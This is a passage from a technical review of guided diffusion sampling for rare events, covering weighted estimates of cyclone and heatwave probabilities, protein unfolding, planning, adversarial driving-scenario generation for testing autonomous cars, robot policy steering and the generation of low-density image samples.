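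The main experiment compared about 4,700 guided September states with the same number of unguided ones. Guidance made cyclones roughly ten times as frequent, and the weights brought the frequency back into agreement with the unguided estimate. For the most confident detections (classifier probability above 0.98), there were 38 guided examples and 6 unguided ones, and the relative error was 34% with guidance and 41% without. An independent storm tracker also detected a cyclone in all 38 guided examples, so these were not just classifier errors.

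Six times as many examples reduced the error only slightly because the weights were very uneven. Guidance doubled the time per sample, extra steps multiplied it by 1.5, and the two runs back to noise multiplied it by 11, so each weighted sample took 33 times as long as an ordinary one. Ordinary sampling would need only about 1.45 times as many samples to reduce an error of 41% to 34%. Manshausen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary sampling currently takes less computing time, but expect this to change for rarer events or with faster density calculations.

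The weights also work best for the quantity the guidance targeted. When Manshausen and colleagues counted states with winds above thresholds of 12 to 18 metres per second instead of classifier detections, the weighted estimate was noticeably too high. Many of these states had no cyclone, so the guidance had not sampled them systematically.

Subedi and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight on their Gaussian mixture, for the event with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. With exact guidance and 50 steps, the density-based method overestimated the probability by 156%, while DireSMC underestimated it by 2%. At 500 steps, the errors were +15% and −1%. With weaker guidance that sent about 10% of samples into the event, which is closer to how Manshausen and colleagues use guidance, the density-based error was +43% at 50 steps and +4% at 500. The density-based errors arise because a finite step back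 towards noise does not exactly retrace the step towards the data. Density-based weights also exist only for finished samples, so they cannot be used to resample partway through generation.

Simulations that run forward in weather time can use resampling without gradients. In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) launch new runs each time a storm's central pressure falls past another threshold, which takes 3 to 140 times less computation than direct sampling. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) use AI forecasts to decide which runs of a physics-based climate model to copy or stop, which takes about 100 times less computation for the rarest heatwaves.

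### Why low density does not mean a rare event

Manshausen and colleagues tried to measure how extreme a weather state is from its density under a model. They studied the Antarctic heatwave of March 2022, when temperatures peaked 39 °C above normal. They trained a smaller model on surface temperatures south of 65°S and used it to compute the log density of historical states.

The model assigned the heatwave a typical density for the time of year, and more extreme temperatures did not generally have lower densities. The season had a much larger effect. Summer states had higher densities than winter ones because Antarctic temperatures vary less in summer. The model did assign hot states a somewhat higher density when the experimenters raised the sea surface temperature by 2 °C than when they lowered it by the same amount, which was the one encouraging sign.

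A Gaussian example suggests why the attempt failed. The joint log density of 10,000 independent standard normal values varies between ordinary samples with a standard deviation of about 71. Shifting all the values so that their average rises by four of its standard deviations produces a rare event, but lowers the log density by only 8. The density of a whole field mostly reflects its many small variations, whereas the probability of a heatwave is the total probability of all fields that are hot enough, and estimating that total requires samples and weights.

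### Combining several tilts for molecules

Chemists have used biased sampling for decades, and Xie and colleagues adapt three of their methods to diffusion models. Their main application is BioEmu, a model that generates the shapes a protein takes at equilibrium. A protein's stability depends on how often it is unfolded, and unfolded samples can be very rare. At a folding energy of −5 kcal/mol, about one sample in 4,400 is unfolded. At −10 kcal/mol it is one in 19 million, and Xie and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling would take about a year on one graphics processor.

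They use Feynman–Kac correctors to sample from several tilted distributions and pool the results. They weight each sample in inverse proportion to the expected frequency with which all the runs together produce it. The normalising constants of the tilted distributions are unknown, but the overlaps between runs determine their ratios. The method avoids the failure that Subedi and colleagues found when they reweighted finished samples, as long as some runs still visit the common states.

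The simplest of the three methods, ΔG-Diff, compares two states, such as folded and unfolded. It increases the tilt stepwise in both directions until each state dominates at one end, adding intermediate tilts where neighbouring runs overlap too little. A single tilt can be enough if it makes both states common. In the two-mode example, each mode receives half the samples at λ = ln 999, so 100 samples determine the tilted odds between the modes to within about 20%, and dividing by 999 recovers the original odds.

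In a one-dimensional test with rare-state probabilities from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶, Xie and colleagues needed only 10 to 100 guided samples, while the number of ordinary samples needed grew exponentially with the energy difference. They describe this as a best case, because they knew the right tilt in advance. They also accepted an error of 1 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of about five in the odds. That is often accurate enough for comparing proteins but would be poor for estimating a heatwave's probability.

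MetaDiff does not require the user to know the right tilt. After each batch, it adds a penalty around the places where samples landed, which pushes the next batch towards new places. In a test with a rare state of probability about 10⁻⁶, MetaDiff reached the state after two batches of 17,700 samples, while 111,000 ordinary samples never did. The user still has to choose the coordinate along which to add penalties, and MetaDiff may miss a state that differs in some other respect.

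UmbrellaDiff holds each run near a different value of a chosen coordinate, then combines the runs into a profile along that coordinate. In conventional molecular simulation, such runs can get trapped. In a two-dimensional test, conventional simulation missed a third state that lay off the direct path between two others and gave the wrong profile. UmbrellaDiff found the third state because a diffusion model generates each sample afresh from noise and does not have to cross the barrier between states.

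### Errors that the weights leave in place

Correct weights recover the base model's probability, which may differ from the real one. Subedi and colleagues measured this difference for their Gaussian mixture by training a network on about 160 million exact samples. The trained model overestimated the probability of an event by 4% when the true probability was 6.9 × 10⁻³, and by 23% for a rarer event at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A climate or driving model is likely to do worse, because this problem was two-dimensional and had practically unlimited data. In the cyclone study, the originally published version of the model produced too few cyclones compared with the historical record. No weighting scheme would have revealed this without the historical comparison. Manshausen and colleagues corrected the shortfall by averaging the network's parameters over the course of training.

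The size of the steps adds another error. DireSMC is unbiased for the sampler with finite steps, but that sampler's distribution differs slightly from the ideal continuous process. For the event with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, with exact guidance and a standard stepping rule, the estimate was 17% too high with 50 steps, 4% with 200 and under 1% with 1,000. For a fixed number of steps, the error is larger for rarer events, because a small shift in a distribution changes the probability of its far tail by a large factor. Users can check for this error by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the estimate changes.

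A missing mode is harder to notice, because resampling can only copy existing particles. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁴, split equally between two routes, and guidance leads to only one of them. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The runs will agree, and the effective sample size will look adequate, because it is calculated only from the particles in the batch. The method remains unbiased in theory, because very rarely a particle will take the other route and receive an enormous weight, but nobody will repeat the experiment often enough to see this. A better check is to lower the threshold until unguided sampling produces a few dozen examples, then see whether the guided samples include every kind of behaviour found among them.

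## Guidance towards a chosen behaviour in planning, driving and robotics

Importance weights matter for estimating probabilities, but a planner or robot usually needs just one good example of a behaviour that its user can describe in advance. Most methods in planning, driving and robotics therefore skip the weights and guide samples directly towards that behaviour.

### Plans guided by their predicted return

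Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) treats planning as conditioning on success. Each moment t of a plan gets a yes-or-no label for whether the move was optimal, and the probability of yes is proportional to e^(r_t), where r_t is the reward at that moment. The log probability that every label is yes is then the sum of the rewards plus a constant. Conditioning on all the labels being yes therefore gives the tilted distribution with λ = 1 and the plan's total return as the reward.

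At each denoising step, the base model draws a slightly cleaner plan from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Diffuser moves the mean to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where J is the return predicted by its value network and α sets the strength of the guidance. It also overwrites the first column of the plan with the robot's current state, so that the plan starts there. Once denoising ends, the robot carries out the first action, and Diffuser plans again from noise.

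Jeon, Min and Park point out in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) that researchers had mostly tested such planners on tasks with a smooth reward and a single best plan, and they built harder ones. In one, an agent in a maze must touch a piece of gold that lies off the shortest path before it reaches the exit. The plan needs to be at the gold for only one moment, but the guidance uses the summed distance from every moment to the gold because the sum has a smooth gradient. The guidance therefore pulls the whole plan towards the gold, while the score pulls it back towards the short routes in the training data. Weak guidance tends to leave a plan that misses the gold, and strong guidance can produce one that the agent cannot follow. The best strength varies from maze to maze, depending on how far the gold is from the ordinary route.

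Their planner replaces the single guided run with a search in four steps.

1. Check which numbers in the state description affect the reward. In a block-stacking task, the positions of the blocks do and the joint angles of the arm do not.
2. Generate a batch of "parent" plans, with a repulsive force that spreads out the numbers without a reward gradient. Reward guidance on the other numbers is optional at this stage.
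3. Pick a random moment in each parent and keep the plan up to that point. Add a moderate amount of noise to the plan and denoise it again in a few steps, this time with reward guidance.
4. Score all the plans and keep the best. In the maze, the score is the shortest distance between the plan and the gold.

| Task (higher scores are better) | One guided plan | Best of many plans | Tree search without step 3 | Full tree search |
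|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with gold, single-task | 6.8 | 21.1 | 24.7 | 43.7 |
| Maze with gold, multi-task | 8.8 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 72.4 |
| Blocks, reward with a misleading peak | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 66.8 |
| Blocks, fixed targets | 36.4 | 45.6 | 46.1 | 49.1 |
| Four-legged robot, goals found | 1.5 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 66.1 |

The fairest comparison for the tree search is with the best of many plans, because the first column uses only one sample in the block and four-legged robot tasks. Against that baseline, it roughly doubles the score in the single-task maze and in the block task with a misleading reward, and raises the multi-task maze score by more than half. It adds only a few points with fixed block targets and on the four-legged robot.

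The misleading block task has a broad peak of reward at the wrong location and a narrow, higher peak at the right one. Methods without step 3 often put all the blocks at the wrong location, because a plan that starts from pure noise gets most of its early gradient from the broad peak and ends up there. Step 3 starts from a finished plan with only part of the noise restored, so the gradient acts on something already close to a feasible plan. Jeon and colleagues make a similar argument for a reward with one peak on the data manifold and a wider one off it. Guidance that starts from pure noise ends at the wider peak, while guidance that starts from a partly noised ordinary sample ends at the peak on the manifold.

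Removing the repulsion in step 2 matters much less. The single-task maze score falls only to 40.1, and the score for the misleading block task stays at 66.6. The search takes extra computing time.

### Making one car dangerous

Safety testing reverses the usual aim of planning, because the engineer wants traffic in which the tested car does badly. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use generative models for this purpose. It lists limited generalisation to situations under-represented in the data as a common weakness.

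Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model*, use an objective that is typical of this work. They choose the vehicle nearest to the tested car as the attacker, call the others bystanders here, and add up three costs:

C = w₁C_bystanders + w₂C_attacker + w₃C_threat.

The first cost penalises bystanders for hitting each other or leaving the road. Two vehicles whose centres are a distance d apart incur a penalty of 1 − d/p whenever d is below p, the sum of their radii plus a safety buffer. The penalty for leaving the road has the same form, with d as the distance to the nearest point where cars cannot drive. The second cost applies these penalties to the attacker, for hitting bystanders or leaving the road. The third draws the attacker towards the tested car:

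C_threat = Σ_t max(0, d(t) − p),

where d(t) is the distance between the two cars at time t. The published formula has "min" instead of "max", which is probably a misprint, because it would give a distant attacker no gradient to follow. Guidance lowers C, so the reward is −C.

The diffusion model denoises a short code for each vehicle instead of its path. At every step, a decoder converts the codes into accelerations and turning rates, and a simple model of car motion converts those into paths. The sampler computes the costs from the paths and passes their gradients back through the decoder. The gradient of the first cost changes only the bystanders' codes, and the gradients of the other two change only the attacker's code.

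This separation matters because the decoder lets vehicles react to each other, so every path can depend on every code. With one shared gradient, guidance could lower the threat cost by moving bystanders out of the attacker's way. The tested car follows its own planner throughout.

*LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three costs but has the language model GPT-4o write the threat term as code from a user's request, such as "overtake and collide". GPT-4o also sets the weights, which are at most 1 for a mild attack and between 10 and 100 for an aggressive one. If the code fails a test run, GPT-4o uses the error message to repair it.

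Both systems learned from nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, and generate six seconds of traffic from two seconds of history. A rule-based planner controls the tested car in both. Each system generates ten candidates per scene and keeps the one that scores best, mainly on the guidance objective. The reported collision rates therefore reflect selection as well as guidance. The table shows how LD-Scene's results changed as the experimenters added terms to the guidance objective one at a time.

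| Guidance | Attacker hits tested car | Attacker leaves road | Bystanders leave road | Attacker hits bystander | Bystanders hit each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26% | 11.44% | 20.24% | 6.12% | 2.86% |
| Threat only | 39.68% | 13.15% | 19.56% | 4.70% | 1.23% |
| Threat and attacker penalties | 39.18% | 10.68% | 18.66% | 5.30% | 0.96% |
| All three costs | 40.75% | 12.52% | 17.95% | 4.93% | 0.66% |

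The threat term alone makes collisions with the tested car about 31 times as frequent, while the attacker leaves the road only slightly more often. The other terms change the off-road rates by at most a few percentage points, and without error bars it is hard to tell how much of that change is due to chance.

The realism measures are also poor even without guidance. The attacker leaves the road in 11% of scenes and hits a bystander in 6%. Some of the off-road cases are harmless. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attributes high off-road rates on nuScenes to cars parked at the roadside, and in its tests replaying the recorded traffic gave a rate of 16.86%. The collisions with bystanders are harder to excuse, because two older methods that optimise an attack separately for each scene, AdvSim and Strive, kept them below 1%, although they hit the tested car in only 23% to 25% of scenes.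 In the first guided system of Peng and colleagues, the attacker hit the tested car in 38.17% of scenes and a bystander in 5.68%.

AdvDiffuser uses a learned reward instead of a formula. A network predicts how many collisions the tested car will have, minus a penalty for collisions among the background vehicles. All the background vehicles can take part in the attack. The rule-based planner collided in 8.45% of scenes with replayed traffic and in 11.03% with guided traffic. Collisions among background vehicles rose from 0.02% in ordinary generated traffic to 0.27% in guided traffic. These rates can't be compared with LD-Scene's, which count only collisions between the tested car and one chosen attacker.

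*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off between danger and realism more clearly, using 100 scenes from a different dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The guidance is a pursuit game that alternates between making the attacker more dangerous and helping the other car escape. The fixed policy that drives the tested car is not named. From the weakest to the strongest setting, collisions between the two cars rose from 18.9% to 47.8%, and the impact speed rose from 4.2 to 7.8 metres per second. The attacker's off-road rate rose from 2.8% to 5.8%, and the distance between generated and recorded distributions of acceleration and jerk grew from 0.53 to 0.66. Without guidance, that distance was 0.46, measured on a set of 500 scenes.

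This distance pools all vehicles and moments, so a single attacker behaving absurdly in heavy traffic would hardly affect it. In a separate test, Phoolari and colleagues guided the traffic away from collisions and road edges. The share of vehicles that collided fell from 4.83% to 4.02%, but the distance still worsened, from 0.46 to 0.51. Some of the lost realism therefore comes from guidance itself, whatever its aim.

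Some departure from ordinary traffic is unavoidable, because by the KL formula, raising the crash rate from 1.26% to 40.75% requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats from the base model, even with exact guidance. An approximate gradient adds further changes that do not cause more crashes. In LD-Scene, going from medium to strong guidance left the crash rate almost unchanged (40.75% and 39.33%), while the attacker's off-road rate rose from 12.52% to 14.53% and its sideways acceleration rose by about a tenth. In some of the scenes without a crash, the attacker may have been unable to reach the tested car within six seconds.

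### Generated crashes and real risk

A crash rate such as 40% depends on the guidance scale as well as on the tested car. Phoolari and colleagues changed their crash rate by a factor of 2.5 just by adjusting two settings. In discussing AdvDiffuser, Xie and colleagues ask how much highly improbable hazards help make driverless cars safer, and suggest assessing how likely a simulated scene is in real traffic.

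A generated crash can help engineers find faults in a planner even if nobody knows the crash's probability. They can replay it and fix the planner, as long as a careful driver could have avoided the crash and another driver might plausibly behave like the attacker. The collision rates above count unavoidable crashes, such as a stationary car being struck from behind, the same as avoidable ones, such as a car failing to brake for an obvious cut-in. Engineers can also compare two planners under the same kind of attack, as in the tests by Pal and colleagues, but the ranking applies only to that kind of attack.

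Estimating risk requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs, and none of these driving studies calculates that. The importance weights described earlier could give these frequencies under the base model, but the simple formula for a trajectory's weight does not account for keeping only the best of ten candidates.

The base model's probabilities may be far from real ones. LD-Scene's unguided collision rate of 1.26% per six-second scene would mean that the tested car collides with a nearby vehicle about once every eight minutes, which is more often than in real traffic. The excess must come from the traffic model, the simple planner, the choice of scenes or some combination of these.

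Without guidance, the model would produce a crash in about one of every 80 scenes. Crashes are therefore not very rare in this model, and guidance towards this broad category mainly saves computing time. Guidance becomes more useful when an engineer wants a specific kind of crash, such as one that follows a sharp turn.

### Steering a frozen robot policy

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images into actions. If it has learned many tasks, a user may want it to perform a particular one without retraining. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) steers the policy towards that task with a separate dynamics model, a network that takes the current image and a proposed action chunk and predicts image features of the final scene. The user supplies pictures of wanted outcomes and, optionally, of unwanted ones.

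Let f(a) be the predicted features for an action chunk a, f_i the features of the wanted pictures and f_j those of the unwanted ones. The reward is

r(a) = ln Σ_i e^(−|f(a) − f_i|/w) − ln Σ_j e^(−|f(a) − f_j|/w),

where w sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The nearest wanted picture dominates the first sum, so the robot can head for one acceptable outcome without approaching all of them. Adding up the squared distances instead did not work, because the wanted pictures may contradict each other. One might show a pressed button and another an open drawer.

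At each denoising step, the sampler differentiates this reward with respect to the noisy action. Du and Song therefore trained the dynamics model partly on noisy actions, without which its ability to steer the policy dropped sharply. They also repeated each denoising step four times so that the policy's own score could partly correct the errors caused by strong guidance. Because the dynamics model is trained with squared error, it predicts an average outcome, and the guidance has a Jensen gap like that of a value network.

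Du and Song's main tests used CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and coloured cubes. With the fixed parts of the desk, DynaGuide raised the frequency of the requested behaviour to 70% on average, 8.7 times the unguided rate. A policy trained from the start to accept a goal picture did almost perfectly on the same test. But when the pictures showed only the target part in the right position, with the robot and other objects placed at random, that policy's success rate fell below 10%, while DynaGuide's was 5.4 times as high.

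*VLS* (Liu, Singh et al., 2026) avoids training a dynamics model by having a vision-language model write the reward. Other networks first locate the relevant objects and reduce them to a few points in space. The vision-language model then splits the task into stages and writes a short program for each, such as one that measures the distance from the gripper to a cup. Each program is differentiable, so its gradient can guide the policy. Guidance weakens as the robot progresses through a stage, which leaves the fine movements to the policy.

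VLS generates a batch of action chunks, pushes them apart early in sampling and resamples them in proportion to e^r, where r is the current reward. Sequential Monte Carlo would also subtract the reward already counted at earlier steps and correct for the guidance. VLS does neither, so its batch does not follow the tilted distribution, but this is acceptable for a robot that needs only one good action. Without the gradient guidance, success on CALVIN fell almost to zero. Removing the resampling or the repulsion had a smaller effect. The full method succeeded in 94% of attempts with movable cubes and 87% with the fixed parts, 15 to 25 percentage points above earlier steering methods.

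Liu and colleagues also tested VLS on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves objects or changes the instructions after training. A version of π0.5, a large robot policy that follows written instructions, succeeded in 23.69% of attempts without VLS and 36.81% with it. The largest gains came in tasks with varied objects, where success under changed instructions rose from 10.5% to 41%.

In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) steer a policy using only its own record of success and failure. They run saved versions of the policy from different stages of training and note whether each attempt succeeded. They then train a network to predict the result from the whole attempt, using attention weights that set how much each action chunk counts. High-weight chunks become examples of success if the attempt succeeded and of failure if it failed. Irrelevant chunks outnumber these examples by more than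 ten to one.

A small classifier learns these three labels and guides the policy strongly away from failure but only weakly towards success. Wang and colleagues explain that a successful chunk often fits just one moment, such as the final grasp, so a constant pull towards it would disturb the rest of the movement. They apply the guidance at every other denoising step to save time, and report consistent improvements on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. However, a high attention weight does not prove that a chunk caused the result, since it may only mark the moment when a failure becomes visible.

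### Learned skills and unlearned actions

In most of these tests, the policy already performed the requested behaviour some of the time, and guidance made it more frequent. PPGuide depends on this because it needs successful attempts to learn from. Liu and colleagues say that the policy already has the skills VLS needs. Their LIBERO-PRO comparison includes two policies that never succeeded without guidance, but they report results with VLS only for the strongest policy in the comparison.

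Du and Song ran the most direct test of guidance towards an under-represented behaviour. They removed 99% of the demonstrations of turning on the switch from the policy's training data, and DynaGuide still produced the behaviour in 40% of attempts. Choosing the best of several ordinary samples did worse, though it used only five samples per decision. The experiment shows that guidance can produce a behaviour that has very few demonstrations, but they did not test what happens when none remain. The policy's training data also still included demonstrations of turning the switch off, which probably involve much of the same reaching movement. The dynamics model was trained on the full data, including the successful attempts removed from the policy's data.

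In another experiment, a real robot arm had learned only to pick up cups and place them on saucers. Du and Song gave the dynamics model 3,648 examples of handling computer mice and steered the arm towards a mouse. This doubled the number of interactions with the mouse, though the arm still favoured the cup. Guidance redirected a reach the policy already knew, but did not give the policy a way to grasp the mouse. Du and Song did not expect the policy to be able to pick up the mouse, so they counted every attempt to grasp it as a success.

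Liu and colleagues had more success when the robot had to place a mug, which the policy had not seen before, on a plate. The score rose from zero to 40% over 20 trials. Grasping the right object earned half a point, so the score could reflect anything from 8 complete successes to 16 grasps without a placement. The policy already knew how to pick up other objects and put them on plates, so the result shows a known skill transferring to a new shape. Testing an unlearned action would require removing every demonstration of the movement and then counting completed tasks.

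New sequences of familiar movements lie between these cases. Guidance can reach them more easily than their overall probability suggests, because the robot chooses its actions in chunks and guidance acts on each chunk separately. Suppose a task requires ten chunks in a row, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. An unguided policy would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts, but guidance only has to produce a one-in-ten chunk ten times, a shift of 2.3 nats each time. In a simple two-dimensional test, Du and Song reliably steered an agent past three nearby squares to a distant one, although the unguided policy went to the nearer squares. On a real robot, each unusual chunk can also lead to a situation that the demonstrations cover less well, so the learned score may become less reliable as the sequence continues.

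## Guidance towards low density itself

The methods covered so far need a description of the behaviour in advance, such as a label, a reward or a picture. Someone looking for solutions that nobody has thought of cannot provide one, so they can only make rarity itself the objective and ask for samples that the base model seldom produces.

The obvious reward is −ln p(x). It gives a tilted distribution proportional to p(x)^(1−λ), a flattened copy of the base distribution. In the earlier example with a common mode at −3 and a rare one at 3, λ = ½ raises the rare mode's share from 0.1% to 3%, but it also doubles the variance of both modes. Increasing λ further widens the modes until they merge. Density alone doesn't distinguish a rare mode from the fringe of a common one. A sample at −4.86, on the far side of the common mode, has the same density as the centre of the rare mode.

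In a realistic model, most of the low-density region lies off the data manifold. As shown earlier, at low noise the log density falls much faster away from the manifold than along it. A low log density may therefore only mean that a noisy sample is noisier than it should be, so *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (Um and Ye, 2024) avoids using the log density of noisy samples as an objective. Work on images has instead looked for substitutes that are less sensitive to excess noise.

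### Distance from the class centre

In 2022, Sehwag and colleagues found that a diffusion model's own likelihood estimates agreed neither with other measures of density nor with human judgement. They measured rarity in the features f(x) of an image classifier instead. For each class y, they fitted a Gaussian with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y to the k features of the training images. The hardness score of an image is its negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian:

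H(x, y) = ½[(f(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_y) + ln det Σ_y + k ln 2π].

Their guidance raises

ln [e^(H(x,y)/τ) / Σ_j e^(H(x,j)/τ)],

where the sum runs over all classes and τ is a constant that sets how sharply they compete. The push leads away from the centre of the image's own class, relative to the centres of the others.

As mentioned earlier, strong guidance of this kind moved samples off the data manifold. A badly drawn picture also has a high hardness score, so nothing in the objective favours a good one. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a second signal. They generated as many images as the training set contained, 1.2 million for ImageNet, and trained a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's hardness score H′ gives a second objective,

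−ln [e^(H′(x,real)/τ) / (e^(H′(x,real)/τ) + e^(H′(x,generated)/τ))],

and raising it pulls samples towards the features of real images. Giving the two signals equal strength worked reasonably well.

Guidance saves more time when the target images are rarer. Generating 5,000 images with hardness scores between 200 and 240 took 1.88 days on one graphics processor with guidance, compared with 1.99 days when drawing ordinary samples and rejecting those outside the range. For the rarer scores between 280 and 320, guidance took 2.8 days instead of 16.8.

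Sehwag and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying its few rare training images. The average distance from a guided image to the nearest training image was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for held-out real images, and the 500 closest pairs contained no copies. This is good evidence against memorisation, although artefacts would also lie far from the training images. Some of the rarity was superficial, because the sampler sometimes raised the hardness score by zooming in, changing the colours or viewpoint, or switching the background.

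### The model's own denoising error

Um, Lee and Ye (2024), in *Don't Play Favorites*, built a measure of rarity from the denoised estimate's bias towards common features. A face with a hat, for example, tends to lose the hat. Their minority score measures the loss:

l(x₀) = E[d(x₀, m(x₀ + σz))],

where m is the denoised estimate, d is a distance between images, and the average is over the noise z. In the first toy case, where the data were almost always +1 and very rarely −1, the squared error at σ = 1 is close to 0 for the common value and close to 4 for the rare one. With squared distance, the minority score is simply σ² times the network's average squared error in predicting the noise.

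They computed this score for every training image, sorted the images into levels from common to rare, and trained a classifier to predict the level from a noisy image. Sampling then uses ordinary classifier guidance towards a rare level:

score + λ∇ln p(level | x_t).

The method needs no class labels, which makes it usable on medical images. *Don't Play Favorites* includes a test on 13,640 brain scan slices, where the rare images show degenerative disease. Recall, the share of rare real images that resemble some generated one, rose from 0.37 with ordinary sampling to 0.47 with guidance. The drawback is the time needed to train the classifier, which Um and Ye put at 40 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

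Their self-guided sampler removes the classifier. At each guided step, the model computes the denoised estimate m of the current noisy sample, adds noise of strength σ_s to it and denoises it again to get m′. The objective is the distance between the two estimates,

L(x_t) = E[d(m, m′)], with m = m(x_t) and m′ = m(m + σ_s z),

and its gradient is the push. The sampler therefore favours estimates that the model itself reconstructs badly.

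Differentiating through both estimates is slow, so Um and Ye treat m′ as a constant. For squared distance, Tweedie's formula shows the effect of this shortcut. The gradient with respect to m is 2(m − m′), and on average

m − m′ = −σ_s² E[∇ln p_{σ_s}(m + σ_s z)].

The push thus moves the denoised estimate against the score, towards lower density in the data blurred by noise of strength σ_s. With enough blur, a tiny step off the manifold hardly changes the density, which may be why the method is less affected by the problem that rules out the plain log density.

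Reducing the guidance strength as the noise fell, instead of keeping it constant, raised precision, the share of generated images that resemble some real one, from 0.56 to 0.87. But it also slightly increased the distance between the generated images and the rare real ones, from 34.0 to 37.8, so this distance alone is a poor measure of realism.

### Rare images without an extra network

Um, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Boost-and-Skip*, drop the gradient altogether. They make the starting noise more spread out than usual and skip the first steps of the reverse process. Their formula for Gaussian data shows why it takes both changes. Suppose the data follow N(0, s²), the score is exact, and sampling starts at noise level σ from points spread γ times too widely. In the notation used here, a sampler that adds fresh noise ends with variance

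s²[1 + (γ² − 1)s²/(s² + σ²)].

For s = 1 and γ = 2, starting at σ = 3 raises the final variance by 30%, but starting at σ = 80 raises it by only 0.05% because later noise erases nearly all of the extra spread.

On the two-mode example, the same idea works better than flattening the density. Doubling the spread around the common mode at σ = 3 brings the rare mode's share to about 2%, while the common mode's variance grows by only 8%. Doubling it at σ = 10 instead gives the rare mode a share of only 0.17%.

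These figures assume an exact score, but a trained network has had no training on images with more noise than their stated noise level. In one ablation, images from ordinary sampling had a distance of 85.0 from the rare real images. Wider noise alone lowered it to 81.8 at best, and skipping steps alone to 55.2. Using both with γ² = 4 lowered it to 23.6, but at γ² = 9 it rose to 219.2 and almost no generated image resembled a real one. The method also needs fresh noise at each step to remove the error in the starting point. A deterministic sampler would keep that error.

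The table compares the samplers by their FID against the most isolated real images, those furthest from their nearest neighbours in a feature space. A lower FID is better. The ImageNet FIDs are for images of 256 × 256 pixels, but the times are for ImageNet at 64 × 64.

| Sampler | Rare faces | Rare bedrooms | Rare ImageNet images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 75.4 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 0.99 |
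| Class centre plus discriminator | 28.3 | – | 10.9 | 2.75 |
| Minority guidance | 27.3 | 41.8 | 11.4 | 2.27 |
| Self-guided, at some steps only | 19.3 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 2.80 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 19.8 | 44.8 | 10.0 | 0.98 |

Boost-and-Skip comes close to the best guided sampler on faces and ImageNet in about a third of the time, though its precision on faces falls from 0.97 to 0.77. It also offers less control, since the user sets only the amount of extra spread and the number of skipped steps.

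A low distance in this table is some evidence that the samples are valid, because the reference images are real. It is weaker evidence of discovery, since a sampler does best by imitating rare images already in the data. A test with a face classifier supports the idea that such images are useful. Adding 50,000 ordinary samples to the classifier's training data lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.746 to 0.742. Adding 50,000 self-guided samples raised it to 0.757, and Um and colleagues got 0.755 with Boost-and-Skip.

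Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, return to the class-based approach but avoid training a discriminator. They use one existing classifier twice, aiming for

p(x_t | y) · p(y | x_t)^(−a) · p(y | m)^b.

The first classifier factor steers the noisy sample x_t away from its class, while the second steers it towards images whose denoised estimate m clearly belongs to the class. As the noise disappears, m and x_t become almost the same, so the two effects nearly cancel when a = b. The steering towards rare samples therefore acts mainly at higher noise levels.

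On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, this sampler had an FID of 4.23 and a recall of 0.67 in one setting, and an FID of 3.04 and a recall of 0.65 in another. The sampler of Sehwag and colleagues had an FID of 5.70 and a recall of 0.68, and ordinary sampling had an FID of 2.08 and a recall of 0.63. The FID here compares the samples with all real images, so even flawless rare images would raise it if there were too many of them. Part of the improvement over the older sampler could therefore come from milder steering. At 256 × 256 pixels, Singh and colleagues show only example pictures from three classes. The classifier is also a weaker safeguard than the discriminator, because an image can clearly belong to a class and still look wrong.

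### A band of rare robot movements

Robotics, unlike image generation, offers a way to test whether a strange sample works. Yu and colleagues use such a test to search for new behaviours. They generate unusual action chunks, repair them in simulation, and retrain the policy on the ones that succeed.

Yu and colleagues measure rarity by the size of the score, which is small near a peak of the density and grows further out. The network predicts the noise in each action chunk, and this prediction is −σ times the score. They standardise each entry of the prediction using ordinary samples at the same noise level, then sum the squares to get a number d.

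Instead of making d as large as possible, they choose a target value d* that is rare but not too rare. The guidance lowers the potential

Φ(d) = (d*/d)¹² − 2(d*/d)⁶ + 1,

which is zero at d = d* and positive everywhere else. The shape comes from the Lennard-Jones potential, a model of how two atoms attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. The two sides are very unequal. At d = 0.8d* the cost is 7.9, at d = 1.25d* it is 0.54, and it never exceeds 1 however large d becomes. The potential drives common samples outwards forcefully but only weakly brings back those that have gone too far. A batch of particles, weighted and resampled with the Feynman–Kac correctors described earlier, compensates for some of the error in the push.

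The size of the score can reveal a rare mode only while the noise is fairly high, as the two-mode example shows. At low noise, the rare mode has its own peak, where the score is zero, so the measure does not distinguish its centre from that of the common mode. At σ = 3, the rare mode has no separate peak yet, and the score at the same point is about twice its typical size. Yu and colleagues apply the potential only at selected noise levels, to avoid constraining the noisiest phase or disturbing the final steps. They also state that d is neither a calibrated likelihood nor a measure of novelty in the task.

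### Repair and retraining

A rare chunk often almost works. The repair step treats the resulting movement as a draft and searches for a successful movement close to it:

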